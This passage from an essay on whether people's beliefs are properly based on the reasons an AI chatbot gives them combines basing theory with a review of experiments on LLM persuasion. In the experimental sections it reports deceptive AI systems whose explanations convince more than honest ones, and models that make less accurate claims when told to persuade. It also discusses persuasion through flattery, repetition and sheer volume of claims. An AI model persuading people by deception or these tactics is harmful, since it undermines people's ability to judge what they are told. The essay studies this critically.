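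Ye objects that a deviant chain can become habitual. Joe always runs when he thinks he is late, and always notices that he is running. He therefore has a habit of believing he is running whenever he believes he is late, but being late isn't his reason for believing he is running. Similarly, Mara might feel sick at every medical explanation and always conclude that the thing being explained is harmful. Turri could reply that this isn't a cognitive habit because the chain passes through her stomach, but Ye thinks it is hard to exclude such chains without also excluding the ordinary brain events between any reason and any belief.

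### McCain's definition

For testing AI influence, the most useful definition may be one from McCain (2011), in *The interventionist account of causation and the basing relation*, because it specifies what to change and what to hold fixed. It relies on James Woodward's theory of causation, on which one thing causes another if a suitably isolated change to it would change the other. McCain holds that a person's belief at a given time is based on her reasons if and only if, at that time:

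- Each reason is a direct cause of the belief. Some change to the reason would change the belief while we hold every other relevant factor fixed at some value.
- Each reason is an actual cause of the belief. Changing the reason from its actual state would change the belief, provided that we may first switch off backup causes whose absence would make no difference while the reason was in place.
- The reasons are enough on their own. If we switched off all the other direct causes and left the reasons as they are, she would still hold the belief.

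McCain illustrates the difference between direct and actual causes with a fire. An agent plants an incendiary device in a room, but it malfunctions. A short circuit then produces a spark, which starts a fire. The device is a direct cause in McCain's sense, because it would have started a fire by itself if it had worked and there had been no spark. It isn't an actual cause, because it did nothing. The short circuit is an actual cause but not a direct one, because it could affect the fire only by producing the spark.

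Requiring a direct cause excludes the spilled tea case because, given the scald, whether the man saw Sylvia makes no difference to his belief about his leg. Requiring an actual cause excludes an argument that could have persuaded Mara but didn't. The definition includes a time because she may later hold the same belief for different reasons, as can happen when a manipulated belief outlasts the manipulation.

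Now suppose three things might sustain Mara's belief. She understands the argument about the enzyme, she likes the chatbot's warm manner, and the warning feels familiar because the chatbot has repeated it in every reply. Only the argument counts as a reason here, though whether the ease that comes with repetition can be a reason is a separate question. All three are present in each of these invented cases:

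| What Mara's belief requires | Is the argument an actual cause? | Would the argument be enough alone? | Is her belief based on the argument? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The argument | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Any one of the three | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Any two of the three | Yes | No | No |
| Both the argument and the warmth | Yes | No | No |
| Either the warmth or the repetition | No | No | No |

Mara might believe because of the argument even if she would still believe without it. The argument, the warmth and the repetition might each be enough to sustain her belief. Removing the argument would then leave the belief in place, just as it would if the argument had no effect. To tell these cases apart, we have to remove the warmth and the repetition and see whether the argument sustains the belief alone.

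McCain intends the definition to be lenient about mixed causes. In his example, someone has good reasons for a belief but also badly wants it to be true, and either would be enough for her to believe it. He counts the belief as based on her reasons, and observes that suspect factors probably influence a great many of our beliefs to some degree. If the definition excluded every belief influenced by such factors, few people would have any well-based beliefs.

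The definition looks harsher when the argument and the warmth are both necessary. Many patients listen only to a doctor they like, and they may still learn from her. If the warmth kept Mara reading until she understood the explanation, it wasn't a direct cause of her belief. Once we hold her understanding fixed, removing the warmth changes nothing, so her belief is based on the argument. If she understood the explanation and still needed the warmth to accept it, the warmth was making up for something the argument lacked. The definition therefore allows a chatbot to be friendly, as long as the friendliness doesn't replace evidence. It also treats basing as all or nothing, though basing may be a matter of degree, a complication that Turri mentions and sets aside.

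### A basing condition for AI influence

McCain's definition judges a belief, while Carter's implants show that we also have to ask what the system did. A basing condition for AI influence could therefore have two parts:

An AI system's influence on a belief is properly based if the person holds the belief because of considerations that support it, and the system changed her mind through those considerations, leaving her to judge what they support.

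None of these philosophers proposes this condition. Its first part comes from theories of basing, and its second part adapts the worry about compulsion. The sound argument meets the condition, but the compliment does not. An implant that installs only the answer fails the first part, and one that installs the explanation but forces the conclusion fails the second.

One part can also be met without the other in an ordinary conversation. Suppose Mara once read the leaflet in the box and half forgot it. The chatbot's question about her tablet reminds her of the leaflet's contents, and she believes the warning because of them. The chatbot's influence is properly based, although it supplied no new evidence. Now suppose she remembers the leaflet well and believes the warning because of it, and the chatbot adds only charm, which would have been enough by itself to convince her. Her belief is still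 well based, but the chatbot's influence on it isn't.

In a harder case, Carter describes a more elaborate device that rewires Truetemp's mind so that the new beliefs fit with all his other habits of thought. An AI system might do something similar by gradually changing what a person finds convincing. Schools do this too, and we usually approve. Under the basing condition, a change in her standards would be legitimate if she had accepted it for good reasons, but someone judging those reasons by standards the system had already changed might be unable to tell whether they were good.

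Influence can clearly meet the basing condition and still be illegitimate. The paid system meets the condition if it persuades Mara with the correct explanation, so its dispositions need a separate test.

### Relying on the argument and relying on the AI's word

Mara can't check the facts about the enzyme herself, so she may be relying on the chatbot's argument, its word or both. We could find out how much she relies on each by changing one thing at a time. If she would have believed a bare "no" from the chatbot, its word is enough for her without the explanation. If she would have believed the same explanation from an anonymous stranger, she doesn't need this chatbot's word. In many conversations she would need both the explanation and the chatbot's word, so her reasons would include the chatbot's apparent reliability as well as what it told her. Experiments could make similar changes to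 test whether persuaded people rely on the arguments.

Taking somebody's word can be a good way to form a belief. Carter and Levy argue in *How We Govern Our Minds Through Others* that the kind of intellectual autonomy worth valuing requires depending on other people, tools and technology. It is hard to say when such dependence is proper.

Bondy and Carter describe several versions of Sam, a woman who believes it will rain. In one, she trusts forecasts and believes it because a reliable one gave a 95% chance of rain, so her belief is well founded. In another, she has seen the same forecast but doesn't trust forecasts and simply woke up feeling sure, so the forecast isn't her reason. In a third, she believes it because of her horoscope, which is a bad reason. Mara's trust in the chatbot could take any of these forms.

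The chatbot's word is then a proper basis for Mara's belief if she has good reason to trust it on this kind of question and believes the answer for that reason. A record of answers that she checked and found correct would be a good reason, which is why her belief counts as well based in the lucky-guess version. A relevant published test might also be a good reason, but fluent prose and a friendly tone would not be.

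Cases where a poor motive leads someone to trust a good source are less clear. Sylvan suggests that a dutiful citizen of North Korea can learn about the local weather from state television, where it reports the weather truthfully, even if her general trust in it comes from patriotism. Ye's account of proper basing seems stricter, because a belief that the broadcast supports the forecast looks unjustified if it rests on patriotism alone. If Mara trusts a reliable chatbot only because it flatters her, the stricter view seems right about the influence, since the chatbot gave her no reason to trust it. If she later checks its answers and trusts it because of what she finds, the flattery need no longer count against her beliefs.

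### Reasons below awareness

People often rely on reasons they haven't thought about. Korcz describes someone who reads in an astronomy textbook that the sun has spots, and only later realises that his belief also depended on evidence that the textbook was reliable. So it would be too strict to require that Mara be aware of all her reasons while she reads the chatbot's answer.

Korcz gives a more troubling example, in which a bar exposes its customers to subliminal messages saying that it sells hot pretzels. Many of them come to believe this without knowing about the messages. Korcz thinks we might plausibly say that a customer who reliably responds to such messages knows that the bar sells pretzels, and so believes it for a reason. He uses the example against Paul Moser's theory, which requires a person to have been aware at some point that her evidence supported her belief.

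On a simple causal view, the unnoticed message could be a good basis, because it is true and the customer responds to it reliably. A doxastic theory would rule this out, because he can't have an opinion about a message he doesn't know he saw. Turri's view could support either answer, depending on whether the customer's response manifests his ordinary habit of trusting what he is told.

The AI version would be a chatbot that flashes "no grapefruit" on Mara's screen too briefly for her to notice. This fails the second part of the adapted condition, because it doesn't leave her to judge what the message supports. She also couldn't correct the belief in the usual way, because if she learned that the chatbot's drug information was out of date, she wouldn't know that this bore on her view of grapefruit juice. The reader of the textbook would see the relevance at once if he found out that the book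 was unreliable. Perhaps Mara needn't be aware of her reasons, so long as she could recognise and question them if they came up. That requirement allows for unspoken background trust but rules out the subliminal message, even if Korcz is right that the customer has knowledge.

### Flowerree's objections

McCain's definition can also count a belief as properly based when one of the reasons for it is groundless. In an example from Flowerree's *Infection and Directness in the Interventionist Account of the Basing Relation*, lightning causes a lottery ticket to appear at Ann's feet and also makes her believe that if there is a ticket there, the lottery is rigged in her favour. She validly infers that it is rigged. Her reasons imply the conclusion and cause her to believe it, but she has no grounds for believing the conditional. Flowerree calls this local infection.

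The flattery version could have the same problem. Suppose the compliment affects Mara's conclusion only by making her accept everything the chatbot says about the enzyme, and she then reasons from those claims to the answer without error. If we hold those premises fixed, the compliment makes no difference to her conclusion, so her belief satisfies the definition.

McCain's remedy is to require that the beliefs she reasons from also be well based. Flowerree objects that this starts a regress, because those beliefs would need further well-based beliefs behind them. One reply is that the chain can stop at something other than a belief, such as an experience, which doesn't need a basis. In McCain's simplest case, a woman believes there is a red patch because she has an experience of one. For Mara, the chain might run through the chatbot's record to her memory of reading the leaflet. Flowerree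 points out that the remedy explains how a belief inherits good standing better than it explains what good standing is, but an auditor may need only the first explanation.

Flowerree also objects to McCain's requirement that evidence directly cause a belief. Evidence appears to produce a belief by first making the claim seem true to the person, who is then disposed to believe it. If we hold the seeming and the disposition fixed, changing the evidence doesn't change the belief, so on McCain's account evidence is never a direct cause and no belief is well based. McCain lets our purposes determine which variables to include, so he could leave out the seeming. But this looks arbitrary if he includes Mara's feeling of sickness. For AI influence, it may be better to drop the demand for a direct cause and ask whether every step leading to the belief is a proper response to reasons. This test would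 accept a seeming that came from following the argument, but not a conviction that came from nausea.

The objection that Flowerree calls global infection is the hardest to answer. Chet, an employer, reads Trayvon's job application and correctly judges it to be weak because Trayvon has little experience. But Chet has an unconscious racial bias, and would have judged the same application differently if the name had suggested a white applicant. The bias affects how he reads the evidence and isn't one of his premises, so we can see it only by asking how he would have judged other applications.

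Mara may have a similar fault if she finds any explanation that names an enzyme convincing. The correct account of CYP3A4 would then cause her belief and support it, and it would be enough on its own, but she would have accepted a nonsensical account just as readily. McCain can reply that her reasons ought to include her grasp of why the facts support the answer, and that this grasp plays no part in her belief if she would accept any explanation that names an enzyme. That seems right, but we can't tell whether her grasp played a part from one conversation in which the explanation happened to be sound. We would have to give her a flawed explanation and see whether she noticed the flaw.

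## Experiments on whether persuaded people rely on the arguments

One way to test the basing condition experimentally is to give people a flawed explanation and see whether they notice. Under McCain's definition, basing depends on what would happen to a belief if one of its causes changed and the others stayed the same. Researchers can't rerun Mara's conversation with a different explanation, but they can randomly divide similar people into groups and change the explanation for one group.

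Ideally, an experiment would give two groups of patients replies from the same chatbot, matched in length and tone, that advise against drinking grapefruit juice with felodipine. Both replies would state this conclusion equally often, because repetition alone can make a claim more convincing. One would correctly explain why the juice raises the level of felodipine in the blood. The other would use as many technical terms but give no reason to avoid the juice. If both groups ended up equally convinced, the content of the explanation would have made no difference on average.

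Real experiments rarely get this close, because changing an argument usually changes something else as well. According to *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), asking a model for a different persuasive style also changes how much it writes, and limiting its length can make it less persuasive. Researchers have several designs to choose from, and each leaves something open:

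| Design | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the facts | Whether the facts, or something that comes with them, did some of the persuading | Whether people followed the facts or were impressed that the speaker had so many |
| Swap in a weak or invalid argument | Whether people notice that an argument doesn't support its conclusion | Whether they would notice a false premise |
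| Change the source label | Whether it matters who seems to be speaking | Whether the argument would have been enough from a source nobody trusts |
| Discredit the argument afterwards | Whether the belief still depends on it | Whether a belief that survives ever depended on it |
| Ask people for their reasons | What they think changed their minds | What did change their minds |

### Taking the facts out of a conversation

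The best-known evidence that AI can change minds with arguments comes from Costello, Pennycook and Rand's *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). They asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, explain what evidence had convinced them, and rate their belief from 0 to 100. A random 60% then had three rounds of conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which had their evidence and instructions to argue them out of the theory. The others talked with it about an unrelated topic, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

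In the first study, belief fell by 16.8 points more among people who had discussed their theory than among those who hadn't. In the second, the difference was 12.3 points. The researchers followed up with people from the first study after ten days and after two months, and found no significant change in belief from the level just after the conversation.

These figures come from the original analysis, which contained errors. In 2026 the journal *Science* published Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, which explains that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a mistake in merging code had added extra rows to the public data. Costello, Pennycook and Rand's corrected dataset, released that September, has 2,044 people in the main analyses, and its summary still gives a reduction of about 20% that lasted two months. In Retraction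 Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan says that he and his students reproduced the results in two independent experiments. The main finding therefore looks solid, though some of the exact numbers have changed.

It is less clear what people's new views were based on. Costello, Pennycook and Rand think the arguments caused most of the change, partly because it lasted. Psychologists distinguish a "central route" to persuasion, in which people think an argument through, from a "peripheral route", in which they respond to surface cues such as who is speaking. Changes made by the central route tend to last longer, but a belief that someone adopts for a bad reason can last too. The researchers also say that each conversation mixed rational argument with social cues, which makes it hard to confirm how people were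 persuaded.

About 1.2% of participants had named a theory that is true, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret programme of mind-control experiments. Their belief didn't fall significantly, and the effect on them differed significantly from the effect on everyone else. We would expect this if the arguments mattered, because there are fewer good arguments against a true theory. But the group was very small, and the result doesn't show whether participants spotted weak arguments or the model didn't argue against the theory.

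*Just the Facts* (2026), a follow-up, tested the role of the arguments by changing the model's instructions. In the No Facts condition, the model had to persuade people without using evidence or reasoned counterarguments. Belief fell by only 3.8 points, about 7 points less than with the standard instructions. In the Just-the-Facts condition, the model provided relevant facts and counterarguments but was not instructed to persuade. Belief fell by 11.6 points, about as much as with the standard instructions. Roughly halving the length of the replies made no detectable difference.

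An earlier abstract of *Just the Facts*, which describes eight conditions and 1,297 participants, reported a null effect without counterevidence. The later figure of 3.8 points is small but statistically significant. Some of that change may not be due to persuasion, because the figure compares each group's ratings before and after the conversation. In the 2024 experiments, belief fell slightly even among people who had only discussed something unrelated.

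The effect mostly disappeared in the No Facts condition but did not detectably shrink in the Just-the-Facts condition, which removed the aim of persuading. Together, these results are good evidence that something about the facts and counterarguments changed people's minds. Length is an unlikely explanation, since the shorter replies worked about as well as the longer ones.

However, an AI that can't use evidence gives people fewer reasons to change their minds, and they may also trust it less. Someone who has just explained why he thinks the moon landing was faked, and gets only encouragement in return, may conclude that the AI has no answer. Facts may therefore persuade people partly by making the AI seem well informed.

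If people respond to the facts themselves, a plain list of facts should probably work too. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*. In the days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, they recruited 789 American adults with conspiratorial views about it. People who discussed their theory with a model ended up believing it 0.38 standard deviations less than people who read a fact sheet or had an unrelated chat. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* reports that the fact sheet contained 15 pieces of information with citations, and that the researchers later added a second experiment after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025.

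Facts seem to work better when they answer a person's own reasons, as we would expect if those reasons supported the belief. But a conversation also holds people's attention better and feels more personal than a fact sheet, so comparing the two changes several things at once.

### Counting the claims

Conspiracy theorists who have just written out their evidence may be unusually ready to discuss it. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues studied ordinary political opinions on a much larger scale in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The model tried to persuade them of a position, and they rated their agreement with it before and after the conversation.

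The researchers randomly assigned each model one of eight sets of instructions. Compared with a control group, opinion moved by 8.3 percentage points when models were told only to be as persuasive as possible, and by 10.6 when they were told to concentrate on facts and evidence, the largest effect of any strategy. Some well-known techniques did worse than the instruction simply to be persuasive, including moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values.

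The researchers then counted the checkable factual claims the models made in each conversation, a measure they call information density. Across the strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all experimental conditions.

The instruction to use facts persuaded people best, but it also led the models to make less accurate claims, so the result is weaker evidence that people respond to reasons. Another model, whose ratings the researchers validated against human fact-checkers, rated 81% of all the claims as accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one study and from 82% to 72% in another.

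That doesn't prove that people ignored the quality of the evidence, because they also heard many more claims. GPT-4o made over 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts and fewer than 10 otherwise. At 62% accuracy, 25 claims include about 15 accurate ones, while 10 claims at 78% include about 8. Even people who responded only to accurate claims would therefore have heard more of them when GPT-4o was told to use facts.

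In one condition, the researchers told a model to use fabricated information, and it was no more persuasive than with the standard instruction to use facts. They take this as some evidence that inaccuracy is a by-product of persuasive instructions and doesn't itself help to persuade. But the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so this condition is weak evidence of how people would react to a model that lied much more.

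The experiments randomised the instructions, not the number of claims. A model that concentrates on evidence may also sound more confident or serious, which could partly explain the link between the number of claims and persuasion.

One month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained, whereas the effect in the conspiracy experiments hardly faded. If lasting change is a sign that people have thought an argument through, fewer people may have done so here. But the difference could also arise because people hear more opposing arguments in a month about taxes and immigration than about the moon landing.

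### Slowing the AI down

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) includes a more controlled test of information density, which limits how much the persuader can say while keeping the persuader and its strategy the same. The test was part of a comparison between AI and skilled human persuaders by researchers at Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute, Stanford and the London School of Economics. In the experiments on political opinions, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with a partner, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether the partner was a human or an AI.

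The AI systems moved opinion 8.2 percentage points more than ordinary members of the public did, 5.9 points more than professional canvassers, 5.6 points more than the top performers in an online persuasion tournament, and 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues themselves, prepared for about eight paid hours each, and could win bonuses of up to £1,000.

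The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The AI still did better by 4.1 points. It normally wrote nearly 300 words and replied in under a second. In another condition, the researchers made it write like a debater, in messages of about 50 words that arrived after about a minute and a half, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

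The limits also cut the number of factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. People rated the slower AI's arguments, and how much they had learned from it, about 12 points lower. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by 6 or 7 points. So the limits mainly reduced the information people received, but they also made the conversation somewhat less appealing.

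Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues give three possible explanations for why more claims would persuade people more, but their data can't distinguish between them. Each claim might add a little support. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener. Or people might treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong.

These explanations differ in what they imply the listener's new opinion is based on. If each claim adds support, or if she finds the argument that matters to her, her opinion may be based on considerations the AI gave her. If she is only impressed by the number of claims, their content hardly matters. The number can be reasonable evidence, because a person who can think of 37 points in favour of a policy may well have a better case than one who can think of two. But it is a poor guide when the speaker can produce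 37 points for either side in a few seconds. The listener would then be making the same mistake as Mara, who takes three trials at face value without knowing that the chatbot picked them from 20.

Some of the findings about accuracy seem to favour this last explanation. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Inaccurate claims correlated with persuasion, and with the feeling of having learned a lot, about as strongly as accurate claims did. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly people felt the partner had lied or made things up.

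But someone can follow an argument carefully without being able to tell that one of its premises is false. If the chatbot told Mara that grapefruit juice destroys felodipine in the stomach, she might reason correctly that the tablet wouldn't work and skip the juice for that reason. Her belief would depend on the argument even though its premise is false. The accuracy findings therefore show that people are bad at checking claims, which is a serious problem, but they don't show that people ignore the content of those claims.

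Speed itself might also matter, because a person who gets 300 words at once has less time to think of objections. If that makes people think less carefully, the AI's effect might fade faster than the human persuaders' effect. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the humans did, so there is no sign that its speed made opinions less durable.

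### Explanations that don't support their conclusions

None of these experiments made the reasoning worse while keeping the amount of information the same. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) comes closer. In it, 1,192 participants made 23,840 judgments about whether pieces of information were true, with an AI system that was sometimes honest and sometimes deceptive. The deceptive system persuaded people more when it explained its verdict than when it only labelled a statement true or false. Its explanations also persuaded people more than honest explanations did.

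However, people found a deceptive explanation less credible if it was logically invalid, meaning that the AI's verdict wouldn't follow even if the explanation were true. Being reflective or distrustful of AI didn't necessarily protect people from deceptive explanations.

Suppose a chatbot tells Mara that grapefruit juice contains vitamin C and therefore raises the level of felodipine in her blood. Both claims are true, but the first doesn't support the second. The experiment suggests that many people would find this less convincing than an explanation that, if true, would support the conclusion. They respond at least partly to whether a reason supports the conclusion, even when they can't check whether the reason is true.

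This is probably the best evidence against the idea that people will accept any explanation. But invalid explanations may also be less clear or fluent than valid ones, and people may dislike them for that reason. The same people also might not notice a gap in an explanation about enzymes. A person who knows little biology might accept any account that named an enzyme, even if she is good at spotting bad arguments about the news.

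### Changing or discrediting the source

Researchers can also vary who seems to be giving an argument without changing the argument itself. In the experiment in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, 955 people who each held a conspiracy belief or another poorly supported belief talked with a language model that used facts to argue against it. The researchers described the model to some people as an AI tool and to others as a human expert, and also varied whether it wrote in a conversational, human-like tone. Beliefs weakened in every condition, with no significant differences between conditions.

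Other researchers have found that the source does matter. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) put their conclusion in their paper's title, *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs not because of but despite being perceived as AI*. According to the review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, their 554 participants discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model, and those who believed they were talking to a human changed their minds more. The review also describes studies by Ji and Zhang in which labelling a health message as written by AI made it less persuasive, but strong arguments partly made up for this.

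Even if the label had no effect, people might still be relying on the speaker's word. Most people probably have some trust in both an AI tool and a human expert, so swapping one label for the other doesn't show what would happen if they trusted neither. Using a source that people have reason to doubt would be more informative. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to talk people out of economic misconceptions, and it was less persuasive when they saw it as politically biased. The researchers had told it to argue for the consensus among academic economists and not to fabricate evidence.

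This finding doesn't mean that people were ignoring the arguments. If Mara can't check a chatbot's premises, learning that it is biased should make her less confident in them. The chatbot's bias shouldn't matter when people can check the whole argument, such as the multiplication showing that 91 isn't prime. A researcher could therefore test whether people rely on arguments in the right way by discrediting the source of both kinds. People who do should become more doubtful about the drug but not about whether 91 is prime.

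In another design, experimenters discredit the argument after it has persuaded people. This gives them what epistemologists call an undercutting defeater, which is information that removes the support a reason gave for a belief without showing the belief to be false. If Mara learned that the chatbot had invented its account of the enzyme, she would have an undercutting defeater for her belief about the juice, even though the belief is true. If she still held the belief just as firmly, it would seem to rest on something other than that account.

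Costello and colleagues gave a correction to people whom GPT-4o had just persuaded of conspiracy theories, and it reversed the effect. The correction both exposed the false claims and included arguments against the theory, so the reversal does not show whether the new belief depended on the false claims. To find out, a researcher would have to withdraw those claims without giving any argument or evidence against the theory, and see whether belief returned to its original level.

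A belief that survives the withdrawal of an explanation may still have depended on that explanation at first. Mara might have believed the chatbot only because of its explanation, then found another reason in the leaflet in the box. Withdrawing the explanation would then leave her belief intact. The test is therefore most informative soon after the conversation, before people have had time to find other reasons.

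### Asking people why they changed their minds

A much easier method is to ask people what persuaded them. When *Just the Facts* did this, the participants who felt persuaded overwhelmingly mentioned the AI's rational, evidence-based approach. The researchers also classified the model's tactics, and only the reasoning-based ones statistically accounted for the change in belief. Both findings agree with the result of removing the facts, which makes the participants' reports more credible than they would be alone.

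People's stated reasons would prove little alone, because people can sincerely give reasons that had nothing to do with what they did. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues demonstrated this in a 2005 experiment on what they called choice blindness. They showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter used sleight of hand to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked the person why they had chosen it. Most people didn't notice the swap and explained the choice anyway. Some mentioned features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

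Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg later did something similar with opinions. People filled in a survey about moral questions, and a trick page reversed the meaning of some statements they had rated. Many of them then argued for the opposite of the view they had just expressed. They must have come up with new reasons on the spot rather than reporting the ones behind their original answers.

Choosing between two faces isn't much like giving up a conspiracy theory after a long discussion, and people may know their reasons better after eight minutes of discussing them. The experiments show only that people can make up reasons without realising it. But even in the flattery version, Mara would give a respectable reason like the explanation she has just read.

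Ratings of the persuader have a similar problem. In their final study, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared an AI with professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children. People could donate any part of a £1 bonus, and the AI raised about 15 pence more per person. Participants then rated their partner on seven ways of encouraging donations, including stirring emotions and giving information about the charity's impact, and the AI scored higher on all seven. The researchers suggest this may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced. If persuaded people tend to rate everything about the persuader more highly, a high rating for the quality of its arguments doesn't show that the arguments persuaded them.

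### From group averages to one person's reasons

Even from a perfect experiment, we would mainly learn about groups rather than individuals. Suppose researchers give each of four similar groups of 100 people a different version of a chatbot. One version offers a good argument, one has a warm manner, one has both, and one has neither.

| Version of the chatbot | People persuaded, out of 100 |
|---|---|
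| Argument and warmth | 60 |
| Argument without warmth | 50 |
| Warmth without argument | 40 |
| Neither | 0 |

Removing only the argument lowers the number of people persuaded from 60 to 40, while removing only the warmth lowers it to 50. If adding warmth or an argument never dissuades anyone, at least 30 of the 60 would have been persuaded by either one alone. These people are still persuaded when the argument is removed, because the warmth is enough to persuade them. A researcher who only removed the argument might therefore conclude that it mattered to just 20 people.

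McCain's definition can still count their beliefs as based on the argument. Experiments that only take facts away may therefore underestimate how many people rely on those facts, which is why the Just-the-Facts condition was useful. But it doesn't test the argument alone, because the AI remained as articulate and apparently knowledgeable as before.

If Mara belonged to the first group and the chatbot persuaded her, then judging by these numbers, the probability that the argument would have been enough for her is about 50 in 60. We can't tell from them whether she is one of the 50 or one of the other ten. We can learn even less about individuals from averages on a scale from 0 to 100. The 7-point gap between the standard conversations and the ones without facts could mean that the facts moved everyone by 7 points or one person in ten by 70.

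Once Mara has read the explanation, she can't come to it fresh again, so no experiment can compare her responses to exactly the same question under different conditions. A researcher could give her a series of explanations about other medicines, some sound and some with a gap in the reasoning, and vary how friendly the chatbot is. If she accepted the sound ones and questioned the others whatever the tone, it would be reasonable to think she had also relied on the reasoning about grapefruit juice. But after the second or third flawed explanation, she might start expecting flaws and read more carefully than she did when she asked about her tablet.

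## True beliefs produced by repetition and fluent prose

Suppose Mara's chatbot ends every reply with a reminder not to take felodipine with grapefruit juice. It never explains why, and she doesn't wonder about it. After a few weeks the warning sounds to her like common knowledge, and she believes it for that reason.

Her belief is true and may well be safe. If the chatbot is reliable about medicines and picked the reminder to suit her tablet, it would have repeated a different one to a patient on another drug. But she has no argument for the belief in mind, either from the enzyme or from the chatbot's good record, so it looks badly based. Still, nobody has lied to her or flattered her, and people pick up many true beliefs in much the same way.

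Whether this counts against the chatbot depends partly on whether fluency, the ease with which a person processes a statement, can be a reason to believe it. Repetition and clear prose both increase fluency, and language models can produce almost unlimited amounts of clear prose.

### The illusory truth effect

People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have met it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino published the classic demonstration in 1977. Their participants rated how likely statements were to be true. Some were true, such as "Lithium is the lightest of all metals", and others were false. According to *That's just like, your opinion, man*, participants rated statements again two and four weeks later, some repeated and some new. They rated the repeated ones as more likely to be true, whether or not they were.

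Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, distinguish two ways in which repetition can make a statement seem true. People may remember hearing the statement before and take that as support for it. Or they may not recognise it, but find it easy to process and treat the ease as a sign of truth. Other ways of making a statement easier to process have the same effect, which supports the second explanation. In one experiment, people were more likely to accept claims such as "Osorno is in Chile" when the text contrasted strongly with its background. In another, they found "Birds of a feather flock together" more convincing than a version ending in "flock conjointly".

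Fazio and colleagues found in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015) that repetition made false statements seem truer even to people who knew better. They concluded that people often rely on fluency before they consult what they know. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) disputes that explanation. In its reanalysis of earlier data, models with fluency first and models with knowledge first fitted about equally well, but two new experiments favoured a model with knowledge first. In one of these experiments, repetition made highly implausible falsehoods seem slightly truer, but it had less effect on them than on plausible ones. Knowledge therefore seems to give people partial protection.

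Repetition has a fairly small average effect on how true people rate a statement. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for signs that small studies had exaggerated the effect, it estimated that repetition raises truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations. The effect was weaker for news headlines (0.17) than for standard statements such as trivia (0.41). Rewording a statement didn't detectably weaken the effect, which matters for chatbots because they can easily reword a claim each time they repeat it.

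Repetition has much less effect on belief if people judge a statement's truth when they first meet it. The effect was 0.10 when experimenters asked for this judgment, compared with 0.42 when they gave people an unrelated task. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing*, also found no effect when people attended to accuracy. A chatbot could therefore give Mara some protection by asking her, when it first gives the warning, whether she thinks the warning is right. However, some studies suggest that this protection disappears after about two days.

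The effect of a single repetition also fades. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, had people read trivia statements once, then rate some of them alongside new ones in four later tests. On a seven-point scale, people rated the repeated statements 0.68 points truer than new ones immediately afterwards, 0.39 after a day, 0.27 after a week and 0.14 after a month. But a chatbot can repeat a claim more than once. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people statements up to 27 times and found that statements seemed truer the more often they were repeated.

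Repetition might work less well when it is obvious. Henderson and colleagues point out that if people notice why a statement feels easy to process, they may attribute the ease to repetition rather than truth. A reminder at the end of every reply is very noticeable, so a persuader might be more effective working the claim into answers about other things.

Repetition seems to change what people infer, which suggests that a higher truth rating can reflect a belief and not just a feeling of familiarity when an experimenter asks for a rating. Mikell and Powell (2022) tested this in *Does mere exposure to ideas encourage belief in them?* Some participants read false statements in a true-or-false quiz, including one that no US astronauts had died since 1986. Afterwards they were somewhat less inclined to accept true statements that contradicted what they had read, such as that the shuttle Columbia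 broke up in 2003. Familiarity should make related statements seem truer, so these participants had apparently begun to reason from the falsehoods. If repetition works like this, Mara might draw further conclusions from the warning, and they would all have the same poor basis.

### Fluent answers from AI systems

No published experiment seems to have exposed people to the same chatbot claim repeatedly over several weeks. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) studies repetition on social media, but it uses language models in place of human users, so it doesn't show how people would react. It also notes that repetition can make things seem more likeable or important as well as truer, and that most older studies don't check whether the effect they found is specific to truth.

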